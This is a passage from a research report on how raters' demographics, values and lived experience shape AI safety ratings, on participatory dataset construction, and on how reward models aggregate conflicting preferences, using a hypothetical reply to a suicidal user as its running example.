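On about 12% of comments, though, the control pool's average differed from the African American pool's by at least a point on a four-point scale, and the same was true of the LGBTQ pool. These gaps went in both directions. Chance probably produced a good share of them, because each average came from only five people. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic and the rest would not, two panels of five from the same population would differ by a point or more about 10% of the time. Comments with large gaps mentioned an identity more often than those with no gap (71% compared with about 49%). That could mean African American and LGBTQ raters know something about these comments that other raters don't, or that everyone finds them harder to judge.

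The recruitment process may also have hidden some differences. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a screening test of what counts as toxic, and the recruiters took the best scorers. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test, but the test still favored people who already shared its definition of toxicity.

### A hundred ratings for each conversation

Google researchers built the DICES dataset to study the same question for chatbots. It contains two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Some were hard to classify. In one, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, the person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. Raters had to decide whether that was unsafe for any reason.

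For the smaller set, DICES-350, the researchers had 123 Americans each rate all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question, and a third of the remaining ratings were unsafe.

Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. A panel of five drawn from the DICES raters would typically include one Black person, and nobody could tell which of her opinions other Black raters share. The full DICES panel has 104 raters, with 21 to 25 in each of its four largest racial groups. Everyone rated every conversation, so no group got a harder batch. Researchers can also draw thousands of small panels from the large one to see how often the verdict depends on who was picked.

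*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of both sets of ratings, found that the effects of race, gender and age depend on one another and on the content of the conversation. A difference between young Black women and older white men might not show up in comparisons by age, race or gender alone. But DICES-350 has only about eight raters for each combination of age group and race, even before splitting them by gender, so one or two unusual people could create such a difference.

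The raters' role seems to have mattered too. Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of those cases (30% of all conversations), the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The experts' job includes writing rating guidelines, so they were probably applying a policy while the crowd was giving an opinion.

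### Newer studies of safety and health

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, which analyzes eight safety datasets, including the larger DICES set. They searched 1,062 candidate studies and found only these eight that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Demographics helped to predict ratings in six of the eight. But on average, demographics accounted for only about 5% of the differences in raters' general strictness, and cultural region also accounted for about 5%.

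That 5% understates the effect of background because it covers only general strictness. A group that is stricter than others about religion but more relaxed about sex could have an ordinary average, and the 5% would not reflect those differences. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided countries into four cultural groups and counted an item as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, and none of the eight raters from secular countries did.

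The 10% figure is probably too high, because the test can count very weak evidence. An item qualifies if two of three raters in one group object to it and none of three in another group do. A stricter cutoff that excludes such a split lowers the figure to about 3%. Even 3% would be a serious problem if it included many replies to people in crisis, but none of the datasets was designed to measure this.

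Raters' backgrounds also predict how they rate AI-generated images. One of the eight datasets, DIVE, comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) and covers 1,000 image prompts, each with about 32 raters. Demographics accounted for 9% of the differences in strictness in DIVE. In a separate project, *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI images higher harm scores than men did.

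*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) is closer to the sleepless user's case. It reports that demographic groups differ over whether a model in a high-stakes situation should gently redirect the user, refuse outright or give practical advice. It also warns against using these group patterns to predict any individual's decision.

There are fewer health studies, and their results are mixed. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) had 100 people in urban India choose between two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. The more educated half gave Verity 64% of their votes, while the less educated half gave it 28%. Gender, parenthood and earlier exposure made no significant difference.

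*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), a study of a chatbot that screens people for depression, found that background predicted much less. Age, gender, ethnicity and education did not significantly predict how people rated the chatbot. Previous mental health support and employment status were each linked to how helpful people found its advice. But these were the only two significant results in 28 comparisons of seven background characteristics, and one or two would turn up by chance.

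### Predicting one person's ratings

A harder test of background is whether it helps predict a particular rater's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. They took a model that learns each rater's habits from that person's earlier labels and added a component for each demographic group. As a check, they also ran a version that assigned people to groups at random.

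The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the model scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation. But the model already had each person's ratings of other comments, so this experiment can't show whether background helps when a developer knows nothing else about a rater.

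Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including DICES-350. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters it had seen in training. Giving it an ID number for each rater improved them far more, and adding the demographics to the ID number made no real difference. For people the model had never seen, demographics hardly helped.

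The researchers also found that the apparent benefit of demographics came mostly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Demographics gave no consistent improvement for raters with common combinations.

The evidence is weaker for chatbot safety than for the other tasks because DICES-350 has only 104 raters. The model had few people from each group to learn from, so it could have missed a real but modest pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse. Still, the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues fits the results for jury learning, where most of the improvement came from people's rating histories.

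### Different averages, similar people

Both sets of findings can be true. Assuming that individuals resemble their group's average is a mistake that statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*. Suppose eight people from each of two groups rate the crisis reply either 4 (acceptable) or 2 (unacceptable).

| | Rate it 4 | Rate it 2 | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 people | 3 people | 3.25 | Acceptable |
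| Group B | 3 people | 5 people | 2.75 | Unacceptable |

The two groups reach opposite verdicts, but their average ratings differ by only half a point, while people who disagree within a group are two points apart. Guessing each person's rating from their group would be right for ten of the 16 people, compared with eight for a coin toss. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from group A gives the higher rating only 39% of the time. Group membership accounts for about 6% of the variation in these ratings.

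A larger panel doesn't fix this. If both groups are large and split in the same proportions, a majority of five raters from group A will find the reply acceptable 72% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so about 90% of the time. Adding raters from one group makes the label a more reliable measure of that group's opinion, which is a problem if the developer wanted everyone's.

The Indian chatbot study is a real example with a bigger gap. Guessing that everybody would choose Max would have been right 54% of the time. Guessing Verity for educated participants and Max for the others would have raised that to 68%, but would still have been wrong about nearly one person in three.

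Professional background has the same limitation. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues didn't share a standard for AI disclaimers, so if a developer hires one psychiatrist to represent psychiatry, the standard depends on which psychiatrist it hires.

### How many people from each group

The number of raters a developer needs depends on how big a difference it wants to detect. Let p and q be the shares of two groups that would call a reply unsafe. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

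7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

raters.

| Share of each group calling the reply unsafe | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 |
| 37.5% and 62.5% (the groups in the example) | 59 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 45% and 55% | 389 |

The racial groups in DICES are therefore just big enough to show a 40-point gap on a single conversation. Most mental health projects, with three to five raters in total, can't detect any realistic difference between groups on a single reply. They could still find that a group is stricter across many replies, but one person's ratings aren't independent of each other, because that person's habits affect all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for comparing two models, the best number of raters per item for DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one measure once the calculation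 tracked each rater's behavior across conversations.

A panel that mirrors the population is a bad way to get enough raters from a small group. About one in twenty adults seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a developer would have to recruit about 420 adults at random to find 21 who had. The developer could spend far less by recruiting those 21 directly and giving their ratings less weight in any figure meant to describe the whole population.

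Few developers could afford this for every reply. Saakyan and colleagues suggest training a model to identify items on which cultural groups are likely to disagree, then sending those to a varied human panel. Their best model was only moderately good at this (F1 score of 0.72), so the panel should also rate a random sample of the remaining items.

### What to ask raters about themselves

No standard list of attributes will suit every task. Education mattered most in the Indian study, but *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found the largest differences between age groups in ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest, as well as age, gender and ethnicity.

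Raters' values usually predict their ratings better than demographics do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested short descriptions of raters' values, which a language model wrote from examples of each person's earlier ratings. In four of five datasets, the descriptions contained more useful information than demographics did, and combining the two generally worked best. The comparison favored the descriptions because they were based on how the person had already rated. But a developer can get the same kind of information by having candidates rate 20 trial replies before choosing the panel.

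For replies to the sleepless user, the most useful questions to ask raters are probably about experience and belief, such as whether they have ever called a crisis line and what happened, whether they have been hospitalized against their will, and whether they think a chatbot should always give a hotline number. No good study has yet tested whether the answers predict ratings of mental health replies. The closest evidence is that disabled people gave higher scores to ableist comments.

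Developers should be careful about selecting raters by their beliefs. A panel of people who think every reply needs a hotline number will prefer the crisis reply, so the developer will learn nothing by asking them. Developers would do better to recruit by relevant experience, ask about beliefs before the rating starts, and publish the mix of answers with the results.

### Asking a model to imitate a group

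Because recruiting raters is slow and expensive, some researchers instead ask a language model to answer as a person from a particular group would, such as a Black woman with a college degree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models, comparing their ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real groups. When the models were not told to answer as a member of any group, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people.

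Telling chat-style models to answer as a Black person made their ratings less like those of Black raters, especially on offensiveness. The models' ratings exaggerated real differences and showed others that don't exist. In the table, one point is one step on the five-point offensiveness scale.

| Group | How far real raters were above the overall average | How far the instruction raised the models' ratings |
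|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Women | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The models seem to have applied a stereotype that women and Black people take offense more easily. Versions of the same models without chat training didn't do this, and their ratings generally moved closer to those of the group they were imitating, so the method has some promise. But developers mostly use chat-trained models as judges.

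Other tests give little reason to trust imitation either. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether each cultural group would call an item unsafe. On the one dataset with raters from all four groups, no model consistently did better than always answering "unsafe". In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), changing the imaginary respondent's age by almost 16 years moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. That study had no individual human data to show whether a bigger change would have been right.

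Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, asked four small models to identify prejudice against autistic people, and gave them autistic people's labels as examples. The models kept flagging words such as "aspie" even when autistic people used them to describe themselves. They also still failed to flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, despite 58 examples of such language that people had labeled as prejudiced.

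Stronger models may do better, but a good overall result can hide a failure with one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checked whether models could stand in for the human raters in DICES-350. Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B passed when compared with the whole pool of raters. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma succeeded, and the other three failed with Latino raters. The researchers could detect this failure only because DICES had 22 Latino raters to compare the models with. A developer therefore has to recruit people from a group before it can know whether a model can replace them.

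## Whether building a dataset with the people affected changes it

People who rate replies can also help decide what a test asks and what counts as a good answer. This is called *participatory dataset construction*, and several projects show that it changes what a dataset contains. It is much less certain that the approach produces better tests than researchers or clinicians would build alone, because hardly anyone has built the same test both ways.

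### What people can decide at each stage

A developer has already made most of the important decisions by the time it asks people to score replies. The table lists the decisions that people who have been suicidal could make at each stage of a project that tests replies to users like the one who won't call a hotline again.

| Stage | What participants can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | What the test covers | Include bad experiences with crisis services |
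| Writing prompts | How the imaginary users talk | Have the user hint at risk instead of stating it |
| Setting criteria | What earns or loses points | Deduct points for offering the hotline again without comment |
| Labeling | How the criteria apply to a reply | Judge whether a reply acknowledges the police visit |
| Resolving disputes | Whose view prevails | Overturn a clinician's pass |
| Governing release and later use | Who may use the data, and for what | Refuse to let a company train a system that alerts the police |

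Participants probably have the least power when they label replies, because they can mark a reply down only for something the criteria mention. They have more when they choose the topics, since nobody will score a reply to a question that isn't in the test. But a researcher who settles every dispute can still undo their earlier decisions, and the disputed cases tend to be the ones participants care about.

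Control over later use is rarer, and few datasets in sensitive domains give the people affected anything like the veto that Te Hiku Media holds. Te Hiku, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of recorded Māori speech from its community. It has refused to hand the recordings to outside companies and insists that projects using them benefit Māori people.

### Questions from the people who would ask them

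The most detailed health example comes from India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organizations that work with local communities. Most of these organizations had already tried chatbots, and they described what people ask and what good and bad answers look like. The researchers sorted the topics into eight themes, such as maternal health and caring for older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

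Fifteen paid native speakers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions. In one, a woman whose first child was born by Caesarean says everyone is telling her to have another, and asks whether she can have a vaginal birth this time. Someone else has heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another describes older women at home who say to breastfeed immediately after birth and hospital doctors who prevent it. A good answer to that question has to help the user deal with the family as well as the doctors.

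A translated exam would be unlikely to contain such questions, and one existing medical test in Indian languages is a translation of multiple-choice entrance exam questions. It's harder to say what a test written only by experts would have missed, because a doctor who hears every rainy season that papaya leaves cure dengue could have written that question too.

The researchers also influenced what people wrote. Coordinators steered writers away from generic or textbook-style questions, and a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The writers were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Poorer and rural patients were represented mainly by the organizations that serve them. The invented questions were less urgent than those people ask in practice. That would be a serious weakness in a mental health test, since someone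 inventing a question while calm may not write what they would type when most distressed.

A survey can reach more people but gives each less control. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. The researchers drew 182 short phrases from the answers and combined them with names, identities and sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair applies the same stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person and to a straight or cisgender person. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person, so 50 means no preference.

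The 20 models tested, all small by current standards, averaged 66.5. They averaged 75.9 on stereotypes about asexual people and 60.0 on those about people described as queer. Some earlier tests would have hidden this difference because they treated all LGBTQ+ people as one group. The researchers wrote every sentence in the test, though the respondents largely decided what it covered.

### Who sets the criteria

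A rubric based on participants' requests can still omit some of them. The Indian health organizations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for important details, which people often leave out. They also wanted it to consider the user's family and avoid diagnosing too early. But Samiksha scored single replies on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of these criteria specifically rewards asking a question first, and a chatbot that did so could lose points for an incomplete answer.

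*Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) describes a US website that evaluates AI models for mental health. The team built it in partnership with the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large organization of people with mental illness and their families. Three reviewers began with 105 questions about topics such as privacy and data storage, taken from the team's earlier site for rating mental health apps. The team then sought feedback from its patient advisory board, users of the earlier site and people at public webinars. It kept 48 of the questions and added 59 about language models.

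Patients had much less influence over the tests of clinical skill. One uses experts' scores for replies to suicidal people, and the team wrote another 75 cases with psychiatry residents. Dwyer and colleagues say that people with lived experience helped develop the site's measures, but they don't identify any question that patients added, removed or reworded. They hope to work with NAMI later to develop ways of measuring the effect on patients.

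*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), a dataset about prejudice against autistic people, shows how a project can adopt a community's perspective mainly by training its raters. Nine undergraduate volunteers labeled 2,400 sentences from Reddit, with three raters for each sentence. At least three of the nine identified as neurodivergent, a broad term that includes autism and ADHD. The researchers kept further details private, so readers can't tell how many were autistic.

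All nine attended an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people and on *neurodiversity*, the view that autism is a valid form of human variation. They received a glossary of 34 terms, which they could help expand. The definition of ableism came from a disability rights organization and includes the assumption that disabled people need to be "fixed". The training also settled some cases in advance. For example, raters learned to treat the claim that a vaccine causes autism as ableist because of the claim's history.

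Autistic people disagree about what counts as prejudice, as Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge. Even the preference for "autistic person" over "person with autism" is not unanimous. In the survey the researchers cite, 87% of autistic American adults held it. The researchers based their orientation and glossary on published work about autistic people's views, and taught that position to all the annotators. This prescriptive approach is defensible because earlier research had often ignored autistic people altogether. But the resulting labels reflect one influential position among autistic people and don't measure how widely they share it.

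The raters still disagreed after the training, with an average kappa of 0.25. Because most sentences were harmless, that figure could mean that pairs of raters agreed about 82% of the time, compared with 76% by chance. The researchers examined 100 of the most disputed sentences and found that 48 used medical language or stereotypes, including the kind of language on which the orientation had taken a position.

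A related project gave raters more control over the labels. In Rizvi (2025), *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, six raters, four of them neurodivergent, labeled sentences in several rounds and discussed their disagreements. The researchers had expected the difference between implicit and explicit prejudice to matter, but the raters found it confusing and replaced the whole scheme with a single yes-or-no question about whether the sentence was anti-autistic. They also wanted to revise old labels as their understanding changed, which AUTALIC's raters could do.

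This is the clearest case here of participants overruling the researchers. Agreement among the raters rose from worse than chance to moderate, but the redesign may not explain all of the improvement, because the raters had also gained practice and each round used different sentences. One drawback of working together was that the raters felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in the group session than they had alone.

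### Comparisons with datasets built without participation

To know whether participation improved a test, researchers would need to compare the test with a version built without participation. None of the four main projects made that comparison when it introduced its dataset.

| Project | Who took part | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | Five health organizations, 15 question writers and 23 raters, some of whom did both jobs | Human raters with automated judges |
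| WinoQueer | 295 LGBTQ+ survey respondents | Models trained on tweets with models trained on news |
| MindBench.ai | NAMI and a patient advisory board | No versions of the site |
| AUTALIC | Nine trained student raters | AI models' labels with the raters' labels |

In Samiksha's comparison, human raters preferred the model Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, preferred Sarvam-M. A fully automated evaluation could therefore have ranked a different model first. The two automated judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human scores. Hamna and colleagues report that people penalized missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the automated judges tended to overlook.

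But this is evidence for using human raters, not for involving them earlier. Native speakers who had never heard of the project might also have preferred Qwen3. Inconsistent human ratings could explain part of the low correlation. The raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, which they found difficult, so their preference doesn't establish that Qwen3 gave safer medical advice.

The project could have run a more relevant test, because its workers had also translated and adapted 260 questions from a chatbot's logs into each of the three languages. The researchers left these out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation. Running the three models on the usable ones would have shown whether translated questions ranked the models differently from questions that people wrote in their own language.

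The WinoQueer study tested a prediction from *Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2022) that training on text by queer people about themselves would reduce bias more than training on news about them. The 16 models tested had an average bias score of 66.5, which fell to 57.2 after further training on news and to 49.5 after further training on tweets. But the researchers found the tweets through hashtags and anti-trans bill numbers, which doesn't establish who wrote them. Tweets also differ from news in length and tone. The experiment compares training text, so it can't show whether the survey made WinoQueer a better test.

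*GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers surveyed 203 Jewish adults to create a similar test, WinoSemitism. They then made a second version of each test, in which GPT-3.5 instead of human experts extracted the stereotypes from the survey answers. Both versions used the same lists of templates and names. The researchers ran 20 models on both versions and checked GPT-3.5's work by hand.

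| | LGBTQ+ survey | Jewish survey |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted stereotypes that weren't in the answer | 31% | Nearly 20% |
| Extracted stereotypes that reversed the answer's meaning | 6% | 3% |
| Variation in models' scores that the two versions shared (R²) | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The two LGBTQ+ tests gave largely different results about which models were more biased. Some of GPT-3.5's errors were also insulting. For example, it turned lesbians' accounts of being catcalled into the claim that lesbians catcall others. Nearly 30% of what it extracted about lesbians reversed the original meaning.

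This shows that a single stage can change a test's results, even when the same people supplied the raw material. It doesn't show that the stage requires lived experience, because a careful outsider would avoid reading errors such as confusing a victim with a harasser. Current AI models would probably make far fewer of these errors than GPT-3.5. The researchers had no second human team, so nobody knows how closely the results of two groups of human experts would have matched.

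A fair experiment would give several teams of people who have been suicidal, and several teams of clinicians, the same budget to build a test. Each team would run the same models on its test. Any two teams would produce somewhat different rankings, so researchers should check whether rankings differ more between the two kinds of team than within each kind. If they differ much more, that would show that participation matters. Deciding which tests are better would still require evidence about what happened to real users after they received replies like those in the tests.

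### Consultation as cover

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns about "participation-washing", in which organizations involve people to make a project look fair without giving them real influence. For example, a company could decide that every reply must include a hotline number, then hold a workshop with former patients and announce that it developed the rule with people who have lived experience.

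The best check is to ask what the participants changed. The six raters in Rizvi's project removed a distinction the researchers wanted. The Indian health organizations changed how the researchers worked. They had no time to write model answers, so the interviews became open conversations. But their request for chatbots that ask questions first didn't become one of the criteria. The MindBench.ai paper doesn't give enough detail to tell what patients changed. Developers could make this much easier to judge by publishing what participants asked for and didn't get.

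*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac et al., 2022) distinguishes participation that improves an AI system's performance from participation in which a community explores its own needs and goals. Someone who rates replies to suicidal users is mostly doing the first, and nobody has asked her whether a chatbot should be handling these conversations alone.

Even limited consultation can improve a rubric, but a developer who has interviewed one former patient shouldn't claim that patients approved the result.

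### Who speaks for a community

An organization such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI) can reach people a developer can't, but it can't speak for all of them. Families founded NAMI in 1979, and relatives and patients sometimes want different things. A parent may want a model to give a hotline number every time someone mentions suicide, but a user who has just explained why they won't call one may not want it.

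Researchers can effectively choose the definition by choosing which organization to work with. AUTALIC, in its orientation, criticized Autism Speaks, a large American charity, for campaigns that fail to center autistic voices. If the researchers had asked that charity to write the glossary, the raters would probably have learned different rules.

Consulting several organizations at least reveals the disagreement between them. One of the five organizations consulted for Samiksha was open to reassuring and slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organizations' representatives also told the researchers that consulting them was no substitute for consulting actual users.

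Surveys reach individuals directly but also miss some people. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American and included too few Black, Hispanic, Native American and older people. Most of WinoSemitism's respondents were white Americans of Ashkenazi background, and the survey collected too few answers about most Jewish subgroups to report separate results. A developer could run a survey and work with several organizations, then pay for extra recruitment where both have missed people. This would still leave out anyone too ill or distrustful to take part.

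### Pay

Critics also object that researchers take people's knowledge, publish it and leave. The five organizations whose advice shaped the Samiksha test received no payment. The researchers limited how much time they asked the organizations to give, and plan to develop a way to pay them as the project grows. They also want to consult organizations throughout future projects, including on draft questions and rubrics.

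The question writers earned 10 rupees per question and 20 rupees per evaluation task. Someone who wrote 54 questions would have made 540 rupees, or about six dollars. Whether that is fair depends on how long the work took. Paying per item also rewards speed, when a rater may need to stop after reading about a suicide. An hourly rate that covers training, discussion and breaks would suit sensitive work better.

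AUTALIC's raters were unpaid but received mentoring, research experience and recognition as authors. Authorship is more than most raters get, and some of the students volunteered because they cared about the subject. But these terms exclude people who can't afford to work for free, probably including many of those with the most at stake.

Felkner and colleagues point out that a small community group without funding may have to choose between asking its members to work for free and not building the dataset. A large AI company can't use lack of money as an excuse for either.

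### Support and the right to leave

The people best able to recognize a harmful reply may also be those most hurt by reading it. Felkner and colleagues describe raters spending hours reading accounts of violence and hatred toward their own communities. They compare this to content moderation, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. Workers told the magazine about lasting psychological harm.

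AUTALIC's raters received warnings and a detailed explanation before they agreed to take part. They could work at their own pace, talk to their teammates and withdraw at any time. The raters in Rizvi's project could use their university's support services. These are sensible minimum protections, but a project about suicide needs more. It could limit raters' daily hours, mix distressing conversations with ordinary ones, let them skip subjects without explaining why, and pay for a counselor who doesn't report to the developer.

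An AI model could also sort the material first, so that raters see fewer distressing items. Felkner and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 partly to reduce that burden. It failed, but a better model might succeed if people checked a sample of what it filtered out. Telling people what they will read and letting them decide whether to take part seems better than excluding everyone with a history of trauma, which would remove much of the knowledge the project was meant to gather.

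A right to withdraw is worth little if people could lose something by using it. A student may hesitate to leave a project run by someone who could later write her a reference, and a paid rater may need the money. Developers can help by paying people who withdraw for the work they have already done and by having someone outside the team handle withdrawals.

Withdrawing data already given to a dataset is harder than ceasing to contribute. WinoQueer's respondents could skip questions or quit during the survey, but their answers were anonymous, so a researcher would have trouble finding a particular person's answers to delete later. Once a company has downloaded a public dataset and trained a model on it, deleting data from the original website changes very little. Consent forms should give a date after which removal is no longer possible, and developers should let people see how they will be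 quoted before then.

Contributors may also object to a use they never expected. AUTALIC is password-protected, and nobody may use it commercially or for automated content moderation without permission. The moderation rule makes sense because a crude filter could silence autistic people talking about themselves. But the paper directs requests to its first author, not to a panel of autistic people. If such a panel had the final say, the community would have some of the control that Te Hiku Media has over its recordings.

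### A record of who decided what

Many datasets now come with a description of the people who wrote and labeled them. Samiksha draws on a framework for such descriptions by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman. A description might show that a quarter of the raters had been suicidal, but a project also needs a record of its decisions to show whether anyone listened to the raters.

An entry for the hotline criterion might read:

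- **Proposal:** A reply loses five points if it offers the hotline again without responding to the user's reason for refusing.
- **Proposed by:** Two former patients, one of whom had a police visit after calling.
- **Objection:** A psychiatrist thought it would discourage models from giving the number at all.
- **Decision:** The developer's safety lead reduced the penalty to two points. Both patients disagreed.

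An outsider reading this entry would know that patients had influence but not control. The reader could also see the objection and judge whether the safety lead answered it well. The two patients should approve the wording first, to protect their privacy.

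## Who decides when the model must give one answer

A developer can record every decision and keep the standards of several groups in one dataset, but the sleepless user will still get only one reply, so some rule has to turn the ratings into a choice.

Suppose the developer has three candidate replies. Reply A is the crisis reply, which asks about suicide and gives the hotline number again. Reply B also asks about suicide, but it acknowledges the police visit and offers a crisis text line instead. Reply C agrees that hotlines can't be trusted and promises to keep the user company all night. It never asks about suicide or mentions anyone else who could help. Three groups score the replies out of 10, and these invented figures are their averages.

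| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| People with lived experience | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| General public | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean of the three groups | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Lowest score from any group | 2 | 6 | 1 |

If clinicians decide alone, A wins. C wins if the developer averages the scores, and it also wins a plurality vote because it is the first choice of two of the three groups. B wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group, because B's lowest score is higher than A's or C's. B also wins if the developer drops every reply that clinicians score below 3 and then lets people with lived experience choose among the rest.

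Each reply wins under at least one defensible rule, and B wins under two of them although no group likes it best. The mean above weights the groups equally. If clinicians instead had between 40% and about 56% of the weight and the other two groups shared the rest, B would have the highest mean. If clinicians had more than that, A would have the highest mean.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

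Many developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model without choosing among these rules. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

Suppose each group supplies a third of the raters and its members all agree.

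| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Reply B | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Reply C | 2/3 | 2/3 | – | 0.67 |

The reason is the usual training formula, which turns the gap between two replies' scores into a predicted win rate. Fitting adjusts the scores until each reply's average predicted win rate matches its real one. Since a higher score raises all of a reply's predicted win rates, the reply with the highest Borda count must get the highest score. Here the fitted scores are about −0.47 for A, 0 for B and 0.47 for C. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing each pair, and a separate score for each reply, so real reward models only approximate this result.

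B still doesn't win under Borda, even though the method is known for favoring compromises. Borda also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Clinicians gave C a 1, but their comparisons would have been the same if they had given it a 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for their studies. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it, while everyone else loses 1 point in wasted time. Including it gives an average benefit of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer a reply without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons between replies alone.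 They also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A strong preference may come from a clinician who has noticed a serious risk, or from someone who wants help starving themselves.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the clinicians badly want to stop C, they can claim to prefer B to A. B then beats A in every comparison, and B's Borda count rises to 0.67, equal to C's.

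If the developer adds a paraphrase of A to the candidates, B beats that too, and its count rises to 0.78 while C stays at 0.67. B then wins because of a near-copy of A, which nobody ranked first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this weakness is especially relevant to language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble other candidates, but someone must then decide how to measure similarity.

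If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the rule changes again, to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. C beats every other reply two to one, so it wins even after the clinicians' maneuver and the extra paraphrase. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore determine which reply users get. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions.

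### Whether a better voting rule would help

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, and researchers have been applying it to AI training. One resulting method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains a model to do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival model. If one reply beats every other reply, an idealized version of the method always gives that reply. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it picks among the three at random. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each rater supplies one comparison, essentially no method has a better worst-case guarantee for raters' average welfare than Nash learning.

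In the example, Nash learning would give reply C every time. That is a sound result for an election, but the clinicians object that C could get someone killed, and a more sophisticated way of counting votes doesn't address their objection.

Reward models can also fail when raters all agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models can give the lower score to the reply that every rater prefers. These models score a reply by adding up weighted features, and the same weights have to fit every comparison in the data. The weights that fit most comparisons best can misrank a pair on which raters are unanimous. Complete unanimity is rare, but a developer could include some pairs on which everyone agrees and check that the reward model ranks them correctly.

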